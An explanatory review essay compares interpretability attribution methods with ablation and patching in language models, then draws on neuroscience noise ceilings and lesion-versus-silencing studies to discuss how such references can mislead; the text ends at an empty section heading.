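Nadaf found almost no agreement between direct effects and patching in reward models, which score a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. A reward model's score is a sum of contributions from its layers, so each layer's direct effect is easy to calculate. Patching swaps a layer's activations between a better and a worse answer. Nadaf compared the two methods on the 32 attention layers and 32 feed-forward layers of two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. The mean Spearman correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027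 for ArmoRM.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, report instead that direct logit attribution agreed very strongly with ablation for individual attention heads in language models completing short everyday stories. They relied on this agreement to extend their analysis to models for which ablating every head would have taken too long.

The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Studdiford and Lupyan tested only attention heads, while Nadaf also tested feed-forward layers. The sharpest disagreement came from the first feed-forward layer, which had the largest patching effect on Skywork's judgement of helpfulness, 30.31 units of reward, but an unremarkable direct effect. Every later layer works on that layer's output, so a large total effect is expected.

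The size of the effect is still suspicious. Skywork's scores for the better and worse answers in this category differed by only 6.4 units on average. Swapping one layer's activations between two answers should move the score part of the way from one to the other, but this swap moved it by almost five times that gap. The two answers are different texts, so the activations at a given position belong to unrelated words, and swapping them may have created activations that never occur in normal use. Swapping was much safer in the other study, where the versions of each story differed by only a word or two.

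Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy, arguing that parallel paths make up for the loss of a late layer. Redundancy can't explain the result for the last feed-forward layer, which had the largest direct effect (5.60) but a patching effect near zero, because no later layer could compensate for it. This layer might contribute about as much to the worse answer as to the better one. Swapping would then change nothing, even though removing the layer would change the score a lot.

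The evidence is also limited. Nadaf patched one pair of answers for each model and category, six pairs in total, and the Spearman correlations ranged from −0.445 to 0.125. In the case with the highest Spearman correlation, the Pearson correlation was 0.42, which suggests that a few extreme layers dominate the Pearson value. Patching all 64 layers took about 30 minutes per pair, so patching a hundred pairs would take about two days and would show how much of the variation comes from the choice of pair.

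A method and its reference can also concern different outputs or intervene in different places. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attribution on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations as a combination of many features, few of them active at once. The attribution scores explained a small classifier that reads the features at the last word of a film review and predicts whether the review is positive. The reference was the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" when they altered a feature. Agreement was weak, with a Spearman correlation of at most 0.28 for the size of the effects. Agreement was weaker still when they altered the feature at every word, although the scores concerned only the last word.

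Three standard attribution methods agreed with each other much better, at 0.42 to 0.80. Their agreement can't replace a check, because the methods may share the same mistake.

### How much the replacement value changes the result

The choice of replacement affects component rankings, circuit scores and method rankings to varying degrees. Li and Janson measured the effect of every attention head and feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small using six kinds of replacement, again on the recipient task. They compared the results with those from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's activation with the one it has when the names in the sentence are changed.

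| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual effects | Optimal effect as a share of this effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Activation from a random prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimised constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual prompt | 1 | 88.9% |

The shares are for the median component. A method that reproduced the counterfactual effects exactly would have a rank correlation of only 0.590 with a zero-ablation reference, and more prompts would not raise it. The optimised constant's correlation of 0.907 shows that it resembles counterfactual ablation, but not that either is correct. Li and Janson think the optimised constant may be the better measure.

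Circuit scores vary even more. Earlier researchers had found by hand a circuit for the recipient task in GPT-2 small, and reported that it recovers 87% of the model's margin between the right and the wrong name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit and changed the test. Some versions gave a score above 100%, and others gave one below 0%. The score depended on several choices:

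- Ablating single connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores.
- Replacing activations with those from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with means.
- Ablating at every word, instead of only at the words that the circuit's description leaves out, lowered the score.
- Computing the mean from more prompts raised it.
- Averaging each prompt's percentage gave much higher values than dividing the average margins.

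The version closest to the original description of the circuit, with single connections at specific words, had a median score well over 100%. Each version would score about the same again on similar prompts, so none of this is noise. Miller and colleagues also compared the procedures of seven well-known studies, and no two were the same.

The choice of ablation also affects comparisons between circuits. Li and Janson asked how much an algorithm could improve on the hand-made circuit for the recipient task. With the usual replacements, it found smaller circuits with 84–85% lower loss, which makes the hand-made circuit look poor. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. They take this as evidence for optimal ablation because researchers who studied the model closely probably found the important parts. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes the hand-made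 circuit is good.

The replacement can also affect which layers seem to store a fact. Causal tracing corrupts the words that name a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, then restores some layers to see how much of the right answer's probability returns. In GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson restored groups of five neighbouring attention layers at the last word. Layers 30–34 recovered at most 20.2% of the probability when random noise had corrupted the subject, and 42.6% when an optimised constant had replaced it. For groups centred on the middle layers, 15 to 23, the average fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant.

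The evidence is mixed on whether the choice of replacement changes how methods rank. Tomsett and colleagues found that the best saliency method changed with the colour of the replaced pixels. In the circuit experiments, Li and Janson's search algorithm beat its competitors on both tasks under all four replacements they tried. A win under all four is much safer to report than a win under one.

### Does each replacement answer a different question?

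Miller and colleagues defend using different ablations, arguing that the ablation is part of the task's definition and so no circuit is best for a set of prompts alone. Replacing a head's output with zeros removes everything the head contributes, including any signal that the next word should be a name. Replacing it with its mean over similar sentences keeps what those sentences share and removes only what distinguishes them. Zeros therefore suit a researcher studying how the model determines that a name comes next, while means suit one who takes that for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name.

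Someone may have good reason to ask what happens when the model receives another name, and counterfactual ablation measures this directly. Li and Janson hold instead that a measure of importance should capture only how well the model could have done without the component, and that only optimal ablation does so. Their proof establishes that optimal ablation is the only such measure for replacements that carry no information about the input.

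The defence applies to choices between well-defined questions. It does not cover the faulty hook, because nobody wants to know the effect of deleting 64 mixed numbers. It only weakly supports zero ablation, where much of the effect may come from giving later layers unusual inputs. It also does not justify scoring a method against a reference that uses a different replacement. If the method estimates the effect of swapping in another prompt's activation, the reference should measure the effect of that same swap.

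### Checks with a known answer

Researchers can avoid relying on ablation by testing attribution methods on a model whose mechanism is known in advance. Tracr is a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of tiny transformers without training, so the researcher knows which parts carry out the program. InterpBench is a later collection of small transformers trained to follow a given circuit. Because they are trained, their weights are more like those of ordinary models.

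Even in a compiled model, the right answer can depend on the ablation. Miller and colleagues describe one that reports, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". The attention head in the second layer uses its connection from the input only to get each character's position, which is the same for every input of a given length. Replacing the connection's values with those from another input of that length changes nothing, while replacing them with zeros removes the position information and breaks the model.

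An earlier benchmark had counted the connection as part of the true circuit, which is correct when activations are replaced with zeros. But the three discovery algorithms it tested replaced them with activations from other inputs, or approximated doing so, and all three seemed to miss parts of the circuit. These apparent failures came from the reference. When Miller and colleagues changed it to match the algorithms' own replacement method, all three recovered the circuits perfectly, both in this model and in another that reverses its input.

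The corresponding approach for feature attribution is to put a known cause in the data. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified datasets so that they knew which features a model should rely on. They found several deficiencies in saliency maps, attention and a method that selects passages of text as reasons for a prediction. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) built images and models for which the relative importance of the features is known, and found that some widely used methods gave high scores to less important features.

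A model may not use a cause planted in its training data. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network trained on artificial images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both determined the right answer. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so an attribution method that correctly ignored the centre would have scored worse against the planted answer. *AttributionLab* therefore specifies both the network and the data by hand, but concedes that evaluating only on hand-designed networks might be biased.

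Even when a small edit to a real sentence is known, the output measure can be an imperfect guide to its effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed made 100 pairs of film-review sentences by deleting the one emotional word from a sentence or adding an emotional clause to a neutral one, and tested whether attribution scores pick out the features whose activation changed. The area under the curve was 0.792 for additions and 0.520, barely above chance, for deletions. GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved in the expected direction for only 70% of the additions and 77% of the deletions.

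Nobody knows how well results from such tests carry over to large models, which learn many overlapping mechanisms instead of one that a researcher chose. A test model can also be too simple to reveal a fault. The compiled model that counts the letter "x" has one attention head per layer, so the projection has no heads to mix. Zeroing that head's slice after the projection removes the same thing as zeroing it before, so the faulty routine that Huang found would have passed the test.

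## How do neuroscientists test models against noisy recordings?

Neuroscientists have been testing models against noisy measurements for more than twenty years. A neuron that fires twelve times when an animal sees a picture may fire eight times when the animal sees it again, so even a perfect model of the neuron will predict some of its responses wrongly.

### The standard experiment

An encoding model predicts how a neuron or a small patch of brain tissue responds to a stimulus such as a photograph. Many of these models predict signals from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygenated blood as an indirect sign of neural activity. The scanner records a signal from each of many small blocks of tissue, called voxels.

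Benjamini and Yu (2013), in *The shuffle estimator for explainable variance in fMRI experiments*, reanalysed an experiment from a laboratory at Berkeley in which a volunteer looked at photographs in a scanner. The laboratory tested a model of each voxel in four steps:

1. Fit the model on 1,750 photographs. Filters turn each photograph into 10,409 numbers that describe the edges in it, and the predicted response is a weighted sum of these numbers.
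2. Show the volunteer 120 new photographs, 13 times each.
3. Average the 13 responses to each photograph.
4. Compute the squared correlation (r²) between the 120 predictions and the 120 averages.

For more than a third of the voxels, the predictions were not significantly better than guessing. Either the model lacked the features those voxels respond to, or their responses were mostly noise.

### Explainable variance

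To tell these cases apart, researchers estimate the explainable variance, the share of variance in the averaged responses that comes from the stimuli. This share is the reliability of the averages, so it limits the r² a model can reach. Researchers often score a model by dividing its r² by this share.

Sahani and Linden (2003) estimated the variance due to the stimuli, which they called signal power, from the fact that averaging shrinks the noise but not the signal. Suppose a neuron's responses have a variance of 5 across stimuli in a single repeat, and a variance of 2 after averaging four repeats. If S is the signal variance and N the noise variance of one repeat, then

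S + N = 5 and S + N/4 = 2,

so N is 4 and S is 1. The explainable variance of the averages is 1/2. A model with an r² of 0.30 therefore explains 60% of what any model could.

The calculation assumes that the noise in one repeat is unrelated to the noise in the next. In fMRI the noise drifts slowly, so measurements taken close together have similar errors. The Berkeley laboratory showed all 13 repeats of a photograph in the same session. In an invented example, the signal variance is 0.20, the noise variance of one response is 1, and the noise in any two responses to the same photograph has a correlation of 0.10. The true explainable variance of the averages is 0.54, but the calculation above gives 0.81 because it counts the shared noise as signal. A perfect model would seem to explain only two thirds of the explainable variance.

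One remedy for noise that is correlated over time is to repeat the same stimuli in several sessions and compare only responses from different sessions. This is difficult in fMRI because blood flow responds slowly, so few stimuli fit into a session. Another remedy is to model how the noise correlates over time. Benjamini and Yu found that a noise model that is too simple can overestimate the signal, while one that is too flexible can overestimate the noise.

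The shuffle estimator separates signal variance from noise variance without a model of the noise. It reorders the measurements in a way that preserves the noise pattern. For example, if the correlation between two errors depends only on the time between them, the researcher can reverse the whole sequence. The photograph labels stay in their original order, so each average now mixes responses to different photographs and much of the signal cancels. The researcher can use the order of the photographs to calculate what fraction of the signal variance remains. If the variance of the averages falls from 1.00 to 0.46 and a tenth of the signal variance remains, the drop of 0.54 is nine tenths of the signal variance. The signal variance is therefore 0.60 and the noise variance is 0.40.

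Benjamini and Yu tested the estimator on 1,250 voxels in the primary visual cortex (V1). The limits it gave correlated above 0.9 with the accuracy of the Berkeley models, while those from other estimators matched that accuracy much less closely. The test assumes that the models suit all V1 voxels about equally well, so that differences in accuracy come mostly from noise. It can't show whether the limits are too high or too low overall, because doubling them all would leave the correlation unchanged. Benjamini and Yu used simulations with a known signal to check that.

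### Split-half, Monte Carlo and analytical ceilings

*Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) compares three ways to compute a noise ceiling for a single voxel.

- The split-half ceiling comes from the stepped-up correlation between two halves of the data. It makes no assumption about the shape of the noise and includes every source of variation between repeats. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues set it to zero when the halves correlate negatively.
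- The Monte Carlo ceiling uses estimates of the signal and noise variances. The researcher draws artificial clean responses from a normal distribution, adds artificial noise, and computes how well the clean responses predict the noisy ones.
- The analytical ceiling is a formula that gives the same result as the Monte Carlo method without any simulation.

The last two methods depend on an accurate estimate of the noise variance. Researchers can calculate this variance from the scanner's time series, but they have to assume how the noise correlates over time. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues also measured it directly from how much the responses varied between scanning runs. With this estimate, the analytical ceiling was similar to the split-half ceiling and close to the true ceiling under several kinds of simulated noise.

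All three ceilings allow only for noise in the test data, as if the researcher had unlimited data for fitting the model. But a model with 10,409 weights fitted to 1,750 photographs needs regularisation, a penalty on large weights, which shrinks its predictions. Shrinking all predictions by the same factor doesn't change their correlation with the responses, but it does change predictive R², which is 1 minus the mean squared prediction error divided by the variance of the responses. If predictions correlate with the responses at 0.80 but have only 0.4 times their standard deviation, R² is 2 × 0.80 × 0.4 − 0.4² = 0.48, while the squared correlation is 0.64. Even a model with exactly the right features can therefore fall short of the ceiling because of how the researcher fitted it.

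### Correcting r² directly

Pospisil and Bair estimate how much the noise adds to the numerator and the denominator of r² and subtract those amounts, instead of computing a ceiling. Noise increases the squared covariance in the numerator as well as the variance in the denominator, because a square can't be negative. Even a useless model tested on eight stimuli has an average r² of about 0.14.

If the researcher rescales the predictions so that their squared deviations from the mean sum to 1, the estimator is

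corrected r² = (C² − σ²/n) / (SS − (m − 1)·σ²/n).

Here m is the number of stimuli, n the number of repeats and σ² the noise variance of one response. SS is the sum of the squared deviations of the averaged responses from their mean, and C is the sum of the products of predicted and measured deviations. With 40 stimuli, four repeats, σ² = 0.25, SS = 12.44 and C² = 5.06, the uncorrected r² is 0.41 and the corrected r² is 0.50.

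Pospisil and Bair distrusted simpler corrections because nobody had compared them directly and it was unclear what many of them estimate. They tested ten estimators, including uncorrected r², on simulated neurons. Six performed about equally well, including two based on signal power and Pospisil and Bair's own, which was slightly but significantly the best. One simple correction, which divides r² by an estimate of the share of variance that is not noise, averaged 0.63 when the true r² was 0.50. The correction based on split halves returned about twice the true value. Another correction gave values that were too low because it overestimates the ceiling. It simulates new responses around the measured averages as if these were the true responses, although they already contain noise.

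The new estimator assumes that the noise is independent between responses and equally large for every stimulus. Neurons tend to vary more when they fire more, so Pospisil and Bair take the square root of the spike counts. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, this makes the noise variance about 1/4 at any firing rate. Researchers who assume that value can correct for noise even when each stimulus was shown only once.

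The correction helped them interpret recordings from V4, a visual area in the middle of the processing hierarchy. They examined a deep neural network that had won a contest to predict V4 responses. After correction, the network explained an average of 57% of the variance in recordings that combine several neurons, but only 35% in recordings of single neurons. Without the correction, a reader could have attributed the difference to the combined recordings being less noisy.

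Some recordings are too noisy to correct. Pospisil and Bair treat a recording as correctable if a statistical test would have a 99% chance of detecting that the neuron responds differently to different stimuli. The table gives the noise-to-signal ratio of a single response at which recordings begin to fail this criterion. Pospisil and Bair report the inverse, the signal-to-noise ratio. The numbers of stimuli and repeats are approximate.

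| Recording | Stimuli | Repeats | Highest usable noise-to-signal ratio | Neurons that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area MT, moving dots | 8 | 10 | 2 | 10% |
| Area V4, three datasets | 350 | 5 | 10 | 3% to 23% |
| Mouse visual cortex, calcium imaging, gratings | 120 | 50 | 100 | 37% |
| Mouse visual cortex, calcium imaging, natural scenes | 120 | 50 | 100 | 25% |

The mouse recordings have by far the most data per neuron but also the highest share of failures. The recording method probably accounts for much of this, because electrodes recorded much clearer signals than calcium imaging in an almost identical experiment.

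### A common mistake with split halves

Many researchers use the stepped-up split-half correlation as the limit on r, although it is the limit on r². *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* explains the mistake with derivations and simulations, and its systematic analysis of the literature suggests that this is the most common interpretation of split-half ceilings. The mistake is easy to make because the stepped-up value is itself a correlation coefficient. Informal teaching may also contribute. In *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient*, the author recalls learning the split-half formula from senior colleagues "almost like a piece of lab folklore".

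*Improving Machine Vision Using Human Perceptual Representations* uses this kind of calculation for judgements of how different two images look. It splits the participants into two groups, adjusts the correlation between the groups upward to the full number of participants, divides the model's correlation by the adjusted value and squares the ratio. The result is too high, by a third if the adjusted correlation is 0.75.

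Dividing a model's correlation by the reliability of the data, instead of by the square root of the reliability, does not change the order of models tested on the same data, but it distorts comparisons between brain areas. Suppose a model's true correlation is 0.60 in two areas with reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.25. The measured correlations are 0.54 and 0.30. Dividing each by its area's reliability gives 0.67 and 1.20, so the model seems almost twice as good in the noisier area.

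### Ceilings from other people's brains

Some researchers compare a model with the brain using representational similarity analysis, which needs no fitted weights. For every pair of images, they measure how much the activity patterns in a brain area differ and collect the results in a matrix. They do the same for the model's internal activations and correlate the two matrices.

Researchers often estimate the noise ceiling by correlating one person's matrix with the average matrix of all the others. Including the person's own data in the average would raise the correlation, because both matrices would share the same noise.

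*A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (2026) turns this agreement into a reliability. It estimates the reliability of the group average by splitting the participants into halves, and then uses

reliability of one person ≥ r² / reliability of the group average,

where r is the correlation between the person and the average of the others. If r is 0.40 and the group average has a reliability of 0.80, the person's reliability is at least 0.20, so the ceiling on a correlation with that person is at least √0.20 = 0.45. The formula gives only a lower limit because people may differ in how they represent the images, which lowers r even if each person's data contain no noise.

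Other studies estimate the ceiling from each person's own repeats. *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain* (2026) correlates the matrices from a participant's odd and even repetitions, and leaves out brain areas where this correlation is not significantly above zero. A ceiling from a person's own repeats includes that person's stable peculiarities in what a model should explain, so a ceiling from other people is better suited to models that are meant to describe people in general. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* takes the ceiling from split halves for most tests, but from the pooled data of the other participants when the model has to predict a new person.

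### Networks vary between training runs

Researchers have mostly treated the model as free of noise, although networks trained from different seeds can learn different representations. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Accounting for the reliability of deep neural networks in representational modeling*, therefore include the network's reliability across training runs in the ceiling. Their integrated reliability is the square root of the product of the brain's reliability and the network's. For the person with a reliability of 0.20, a network reliability of 0.90 would lower the ceiling from 0.45 to 0.42. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *How to estimate noise ceilings for computational models of visual cortex*, combine trials, subjects and training runs in one ceiling, and report that model reliability has a striking effect on it.

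They applied integrated reliability to image networks trained from different seeds and to fMRI recordings from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of brain responses to photographs. They analyzed each principal component separately. These components are patterns of activity ranked by how much variance they explain. The similarity between networks and brains fell quickly from the top components to the lower ones, but many of the lower ones were reliable in both, so noise doesn't explain the mismatch in those components. If a score reaches the ceiling, the model may be correct, and finding any remaining flaws would require more reliable recordings and networks.

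*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (2026) instead sets the network's reliability to 1, because its outputs don't vary. This suits a claim about one network, but not a claim about an architecture. The study also computes each reliability in the brain data three ways, one for each repetition of the images, and keeps the highest. The highest of three noisy estimates tends to be too high, so a ceiling based on it would make the networks look less like the brain than they are.

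### Ranking models by how well they predict the brain

Benchmarks of this kind can detect large differences between models. *Brain-Score*, a collection of benchmarks, rates vision models by how well they match recordings and behaviour. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) recounts that such research has found deep networks match the brain better than older computer vision models do. But the review also plots scores on nine visual datasets in order of model submission, and the scores have been flat for six years. Researchers collected many of the standard datasets more than a decade ago for other purposes, so the images may not suit a comparison of today's models.

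Very different models can reach similar scores. In some of the comparisons in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), networks trained on images predicted activity in the visual cortex about as accurately as networks with random weights. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) also cites several studies in which different similarity measures ranked the same models differently. Noise ceilings cannot resolve these cases, because they do not change the order of the models.

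Neuroscientists can't tell from real recordings whether they have ranked models correctly, because nobody knows the correct model of the brain. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) therefore replaced the recordings with the activations of an artificial network and checked whether standard methods could pick out that network from several candidates. In an earlier version (2022), they had described the methods' performance as "quite variable" even when the correct network was among the candidates. Performance also depended on the score and the dataset.

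The errors depended on the method. Linear regression, which fits weights to each candidate, identified most but not all of the networks. Centered kernel alignment, which compares similarity structure without fitting anything, ranked the correct network first when it was a candidate. When Han and colleagues removed the correct network from the list, this method could not reliably tell whether the activations came from a convolutional network or a transformer, which are quite different designs. The activations had no noise, so noise can't have caused these failures.

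Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, added realistic noise. They used human choices instead of brain recordings, because it is hard to simulate the noise in recordings faithfully. In the original experiment, people saw three images and picked the odd one out. Avitan and Golan's simulation had four steps:

1. Fit 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human choices, using a linear transformation of each network's features.
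2. Adjust the randomness of each network's choices until they are as variable as those of people, who agreed with the majority of other participants 67.8% of the time.
3. Let one network generate artificial choices, and fit all 20 networks to them from scratch.
4. Check whether the network that generated the choices predicts new ones best.

They ran this 600 times for each amount of data. Guessing would identify the right network 5% of the time. The correct network won more often as the data grew, but its success rate levelled off below 80%, even with millions of choices. More data would have fixed this if noise were the only problem. The errors were also systematic, with some networks often winning on data that other networks had generated.

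Avitan and Golan attribute the errors mainly to the linear transformation, which changes the similarity structure of a network's features. When the fit starts again from the original features, the correct network may be further than a rival from the structure that produced the data. A flexible fit improves every model's predictions but makes the models harder to tell apart. In a study they cite, Schütt and colleagues used a method without fitted weights to recover which cortical area realistic samples of fMRI and calcium-imaging data came from.

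Several recent studies look for differences between models that a single score misses. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* examines which reproducible patterns in the brain's responses each model predicts. It found that trained and random networks with similar accuracy captured different patterns. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) limits how many of a model's units the regression may use, because two models can make identical predictions even if one needs a single unit to match a neuron and the other needs hundreds. In V2, the visual area after V1, the models differed mainly in how much their few most predictive units explained. Each further unit added about the same amount across models.

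## Where does the comparison with neural recordings fail?

The comparison holds when a measurement contains real randomness. Retraining a model with a new seed or sampling a second text is like showing an animal the same picture again, and the attenuation formula applies unchanged. The amounts of noise are also similar. One retraining on CIFAR-10 had a median noise-to-signal ratio of 3.43, and the mouse neurons that Pospisil and Bair studied had median ratios of about 5 and 8.

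Runs with different seeds fit the formula's assumptions better than repeated neural recordings do. Researchers can draw seeds independently, so one unusual run doesn't make the next more likely to be unusual. Repeated recordings can be less independent, because fMRI noise drifts and an animal can learn or lose interest during an experiment. Runs of a model behind a commercial interface can have the same problem, because the model's owner can change it between repeats.

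### Most noise in a frozen network comes from the choice of prompts

In a frozen network (one that has finished training), the effect of an ablation varies mainly from prompt to prompt. Prompts correspond to the pictures shown in a neuroscience experiment, rather than to repeated showings of one picture.

In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) distinguish three levels at which a result can generalise: to new measurements of the same stimuli, to new stimuli of the same kind, and to stimuli of a different kind. A program trained to tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog by the retinal activity they cause will probably succeed on new measurements of the same two photographs, because any two images cause different activity in the retina. Showing that the retina separates cats from dogs requires a test on other cats and dogs. In a frozen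 network, repeated measurements of the same prompts are identical. Split halves of a prompt set test the second level, and prompts written from new templates come closer to testing the third.

Variation between prompts can therefore be what a researcher wants to explain. For example, ablating a head might lower the log-probability of the right word by 0.4 nats on prompts that contain a name and raise it by 0.4 nats on the rest, so the average effect over a balanced set would be zero. A reliability calculation would treat the whole difference as noise, although the difference is perfectly repeatable and describes the head better than the average does.

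Researchers can avoid this by comparing scores with ablation effects separately on each prompt. The reference is then exact, so the noise ceiling is 1. Many gradient methods already produce a score for every prompt before averaging. This is a stricter test because the method's own errors no longer average out, and the result applies only to the prompts tested.

### A ceiling can describe a budget

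The Berkeley volunteer saw each of the 120 test photographs 13 times, and more repeats would have meant more hours in the scanner. For a frozen network, a researcher can usually run more prompts. In the example of ten attention heads, three prompts gave the eight minor heads a ceiling of 0.23. If the noise estimate is right, about 500 prompts would raise it to 0.95. At eleven runs per prompt, that is 5,500 runs, which takes little compute for a small model.

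Retraining is more like an animal experiment, especially when the model is large. With a noise-to-signal ratio of 3.43, a ceiling of 0.99 requires about 170 seeds per subset, or 17,000 models for 100 subsets. Training that many of the fast CIFAR-10 classifiers, at 17 seconds each, would take just over three days on one GPU. If each model took an hour, it would take almost two years.

A low noise ceiling for a frozen network often means only that the researchers measured too few prompts, so papers should report the number of prompts along with the ceiling.

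### Ablation resembles a lesion more than a recording

A neural recording can be imprecise, but it measures a response that the brain produced. An ablation puts the network in a state it would not have reached by itself, so its main risk is bias. The closest counterparts to ablation in neuroscience are lesions, which destroy tissue permanently, and temporary silencing with drugs or optogenetics. Optogenetics uses light to control neurons that researchers have genetically modified to respond to it.

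Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found that temporarily silencing a brain area and permanently lesioning it can have opposite effects. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. When five trained rats received muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, in the part of the motor cortex that controls the paw, their performance collapsed. Rats with motor cortex lesions performed the skill as before when first tested five to ten days later, although they had not practised in between.

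According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Bence Ölveczky, who led the research, discovered the discrepancy after accidentally damaging one rat's motor cortex during an injection. He decided to destroy the area completely, and ten days later the rat could still press the lever correctly.

Rats didn't allow the team to find out why, because nobody had mapped the circuits behind the skill. Zebra finches did. Their song depends on a brain area called HVC, which receives input from another area, Nif. The experiment had three parts:

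1. Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif in five birds. When the birds sang again two days later, their songs were much the same as before.
2. They silenced Nif with muscimol in five other birds. The birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but the songs had lost their structure and resembled those of birds without an HVC. Injections above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.
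3. They destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. The lesion was nearly complete in four of eleven birds. In these four, activity in HVC dropped at once and recovered over several hours, and its pattern during song returned to normal within about three days.

The more of Nif a lesion destroyed, the more HVC's activity changed. Nif therefore seems to supply HVC with excitation that it needs to work, but not with the song itself. Otchy and colleagues call such an area permissive. They call an area instructive if it contributes information or computation that the behaviour needs and nothing else supplies. In a simulation, HVC recovered once its neurons adjusted their own sensitivity to make up for the missing input, though Otchy and colleagues acknowledge that the real mechanism could be different.

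### Replies to the silencing experiments

Nobody quoted in the press disputed the result. Giulio Tononi, in The Scientist's *Complications of Brain Manipulations*, said that researchers could have suspected effects at a distance but that no one had shown them so explicitly. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, told Scientific American that the difference did not surprise him, because the brain works on several time scales and any manipulation may show only part of the picture. Richard Mooney, who studies songbirds, advised particular care when using temporary methods to map entirely new circuits. Ölveczky declined to call earlier studies wrong. In a later review, *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, Wolff and Ölveczky (2018) wrote that the difficulty arises in systems whose functions are spread over large networks.

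In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2023) used light to silence the primary visual cortex (V1) of 13 mice while the mice tried to detect faint patterns. Silencing V1 on a third of the trials badly impaired the mice. The researchers then kept the light on for whole sessions, and by the first full day the mice had largely recovered. When the researchers went back to silencing V1 on a third of the trials, the deficit returned.

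Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally use V1 for the task and switch to other areas when it is unavailable. If V1 were merely permissive, the areas that had adjusted to its absence should have coped with the last stage. The adjustment does not seem to have worn off overnight, because the mice did not start each session of continuous silencing badly.

The table compares the two kinds of manipulation. The results for the auditory cortex and the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers, come from other studies that Quintana and colleagues summarise.

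| Area and task | Temporary silencing | Permanent lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Rat motor cortex, lever pressing | Severe deficit | No deficit after 5–10 days |
| Zebra finch Nif, song | Severe deficit | Song normal after 2 days |
| Barrel cortex, whisker task | Deficit | Full recovery in about 2 days, with practice |
| Mouse auditory cortex, telling tones apart | No recovery during prolonged silencing | Recovery within hours |
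| Mouse V1, detecting faint patterns | Deficit, then recovery under continuous silencing | Deficit, then partial recovery within a week |

Lesions are not a clean reference either. In the mice with V1 lesions, many neurons had also disappeared from the visual part of the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes to V1. Some of the lasting deficit could come from that loss.

Silencing some neurons can even raise activity in neighbouring cells. Andrei, Debes and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, silenced a small spot in the V1 of two monkeys and recorded about 300 micrometres away. Of the neurons that responded, 42.5% fired less at every level of contrast, while the other 57.5% fired more at some or all levels. The monkeys' detection got worse consistently only when activity fell uniformly at both places. Effects on distant areas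 can be more orderly. *Multiscale chemogenetic dissection of fronto-temporal top-down regulation for object memory in primates* reports that silencing the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, lowered activity in connected areas in a pattern that their connectivity at rest predicted.

### Side effects are easier to trace in a network

Ablating a head in a frozen network corresponds to temporary silencing. Because the weights stay fixed, the network can't adjust over time as HVC did over several days. Other components can compensate, but only within the same run. Training a network without the component is the closest equivalent to a permanent lesion followed by recovery. Basavaraj and Kumar did this by applying their edit from the start of training. This kind of experiment can give a different result from ablating a finished model, just as permanent lesions and temporary silencing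 gave different results in rats.

In a network, testing for a permissive role takes two runs instead of several days. Zero ablation, like muscimol, removes the steady part of a component's output along with the varying part, while mean ablation keeps the steady part. A head that matters under zero ablation but not under mean ablation is a good candidate for a permissive role.

In a network, a researcher can also see every side effect of an ablation. Ablating a head on a fixed text can't change earlier layers or the other heads in its own layer, and the researcher can record every later component. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) explain that in a brain, an experimenter who controls the neurons from area A to area B can show that they affect both B and the animal's behaviour. The link between B and the behaviour remains a correlation unless the experimenter rules out side effects elsewhere. In a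 network, the researcher can hold all other components at their normal values and change only the one that plays B's role.

Neuroscientists would also like to keep manipulated activity within its natural range. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* describes this as an emerging challenge, because it requires stimulating many neurons in a pattern that the circuit could have produced. In an artificial network, a single line of code can do this for one component by copying its activation from another prompt. The copied activation may still be inconsistent with the rest of the network's activity, so copying reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it.

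### Copies, subjects and shared random draws

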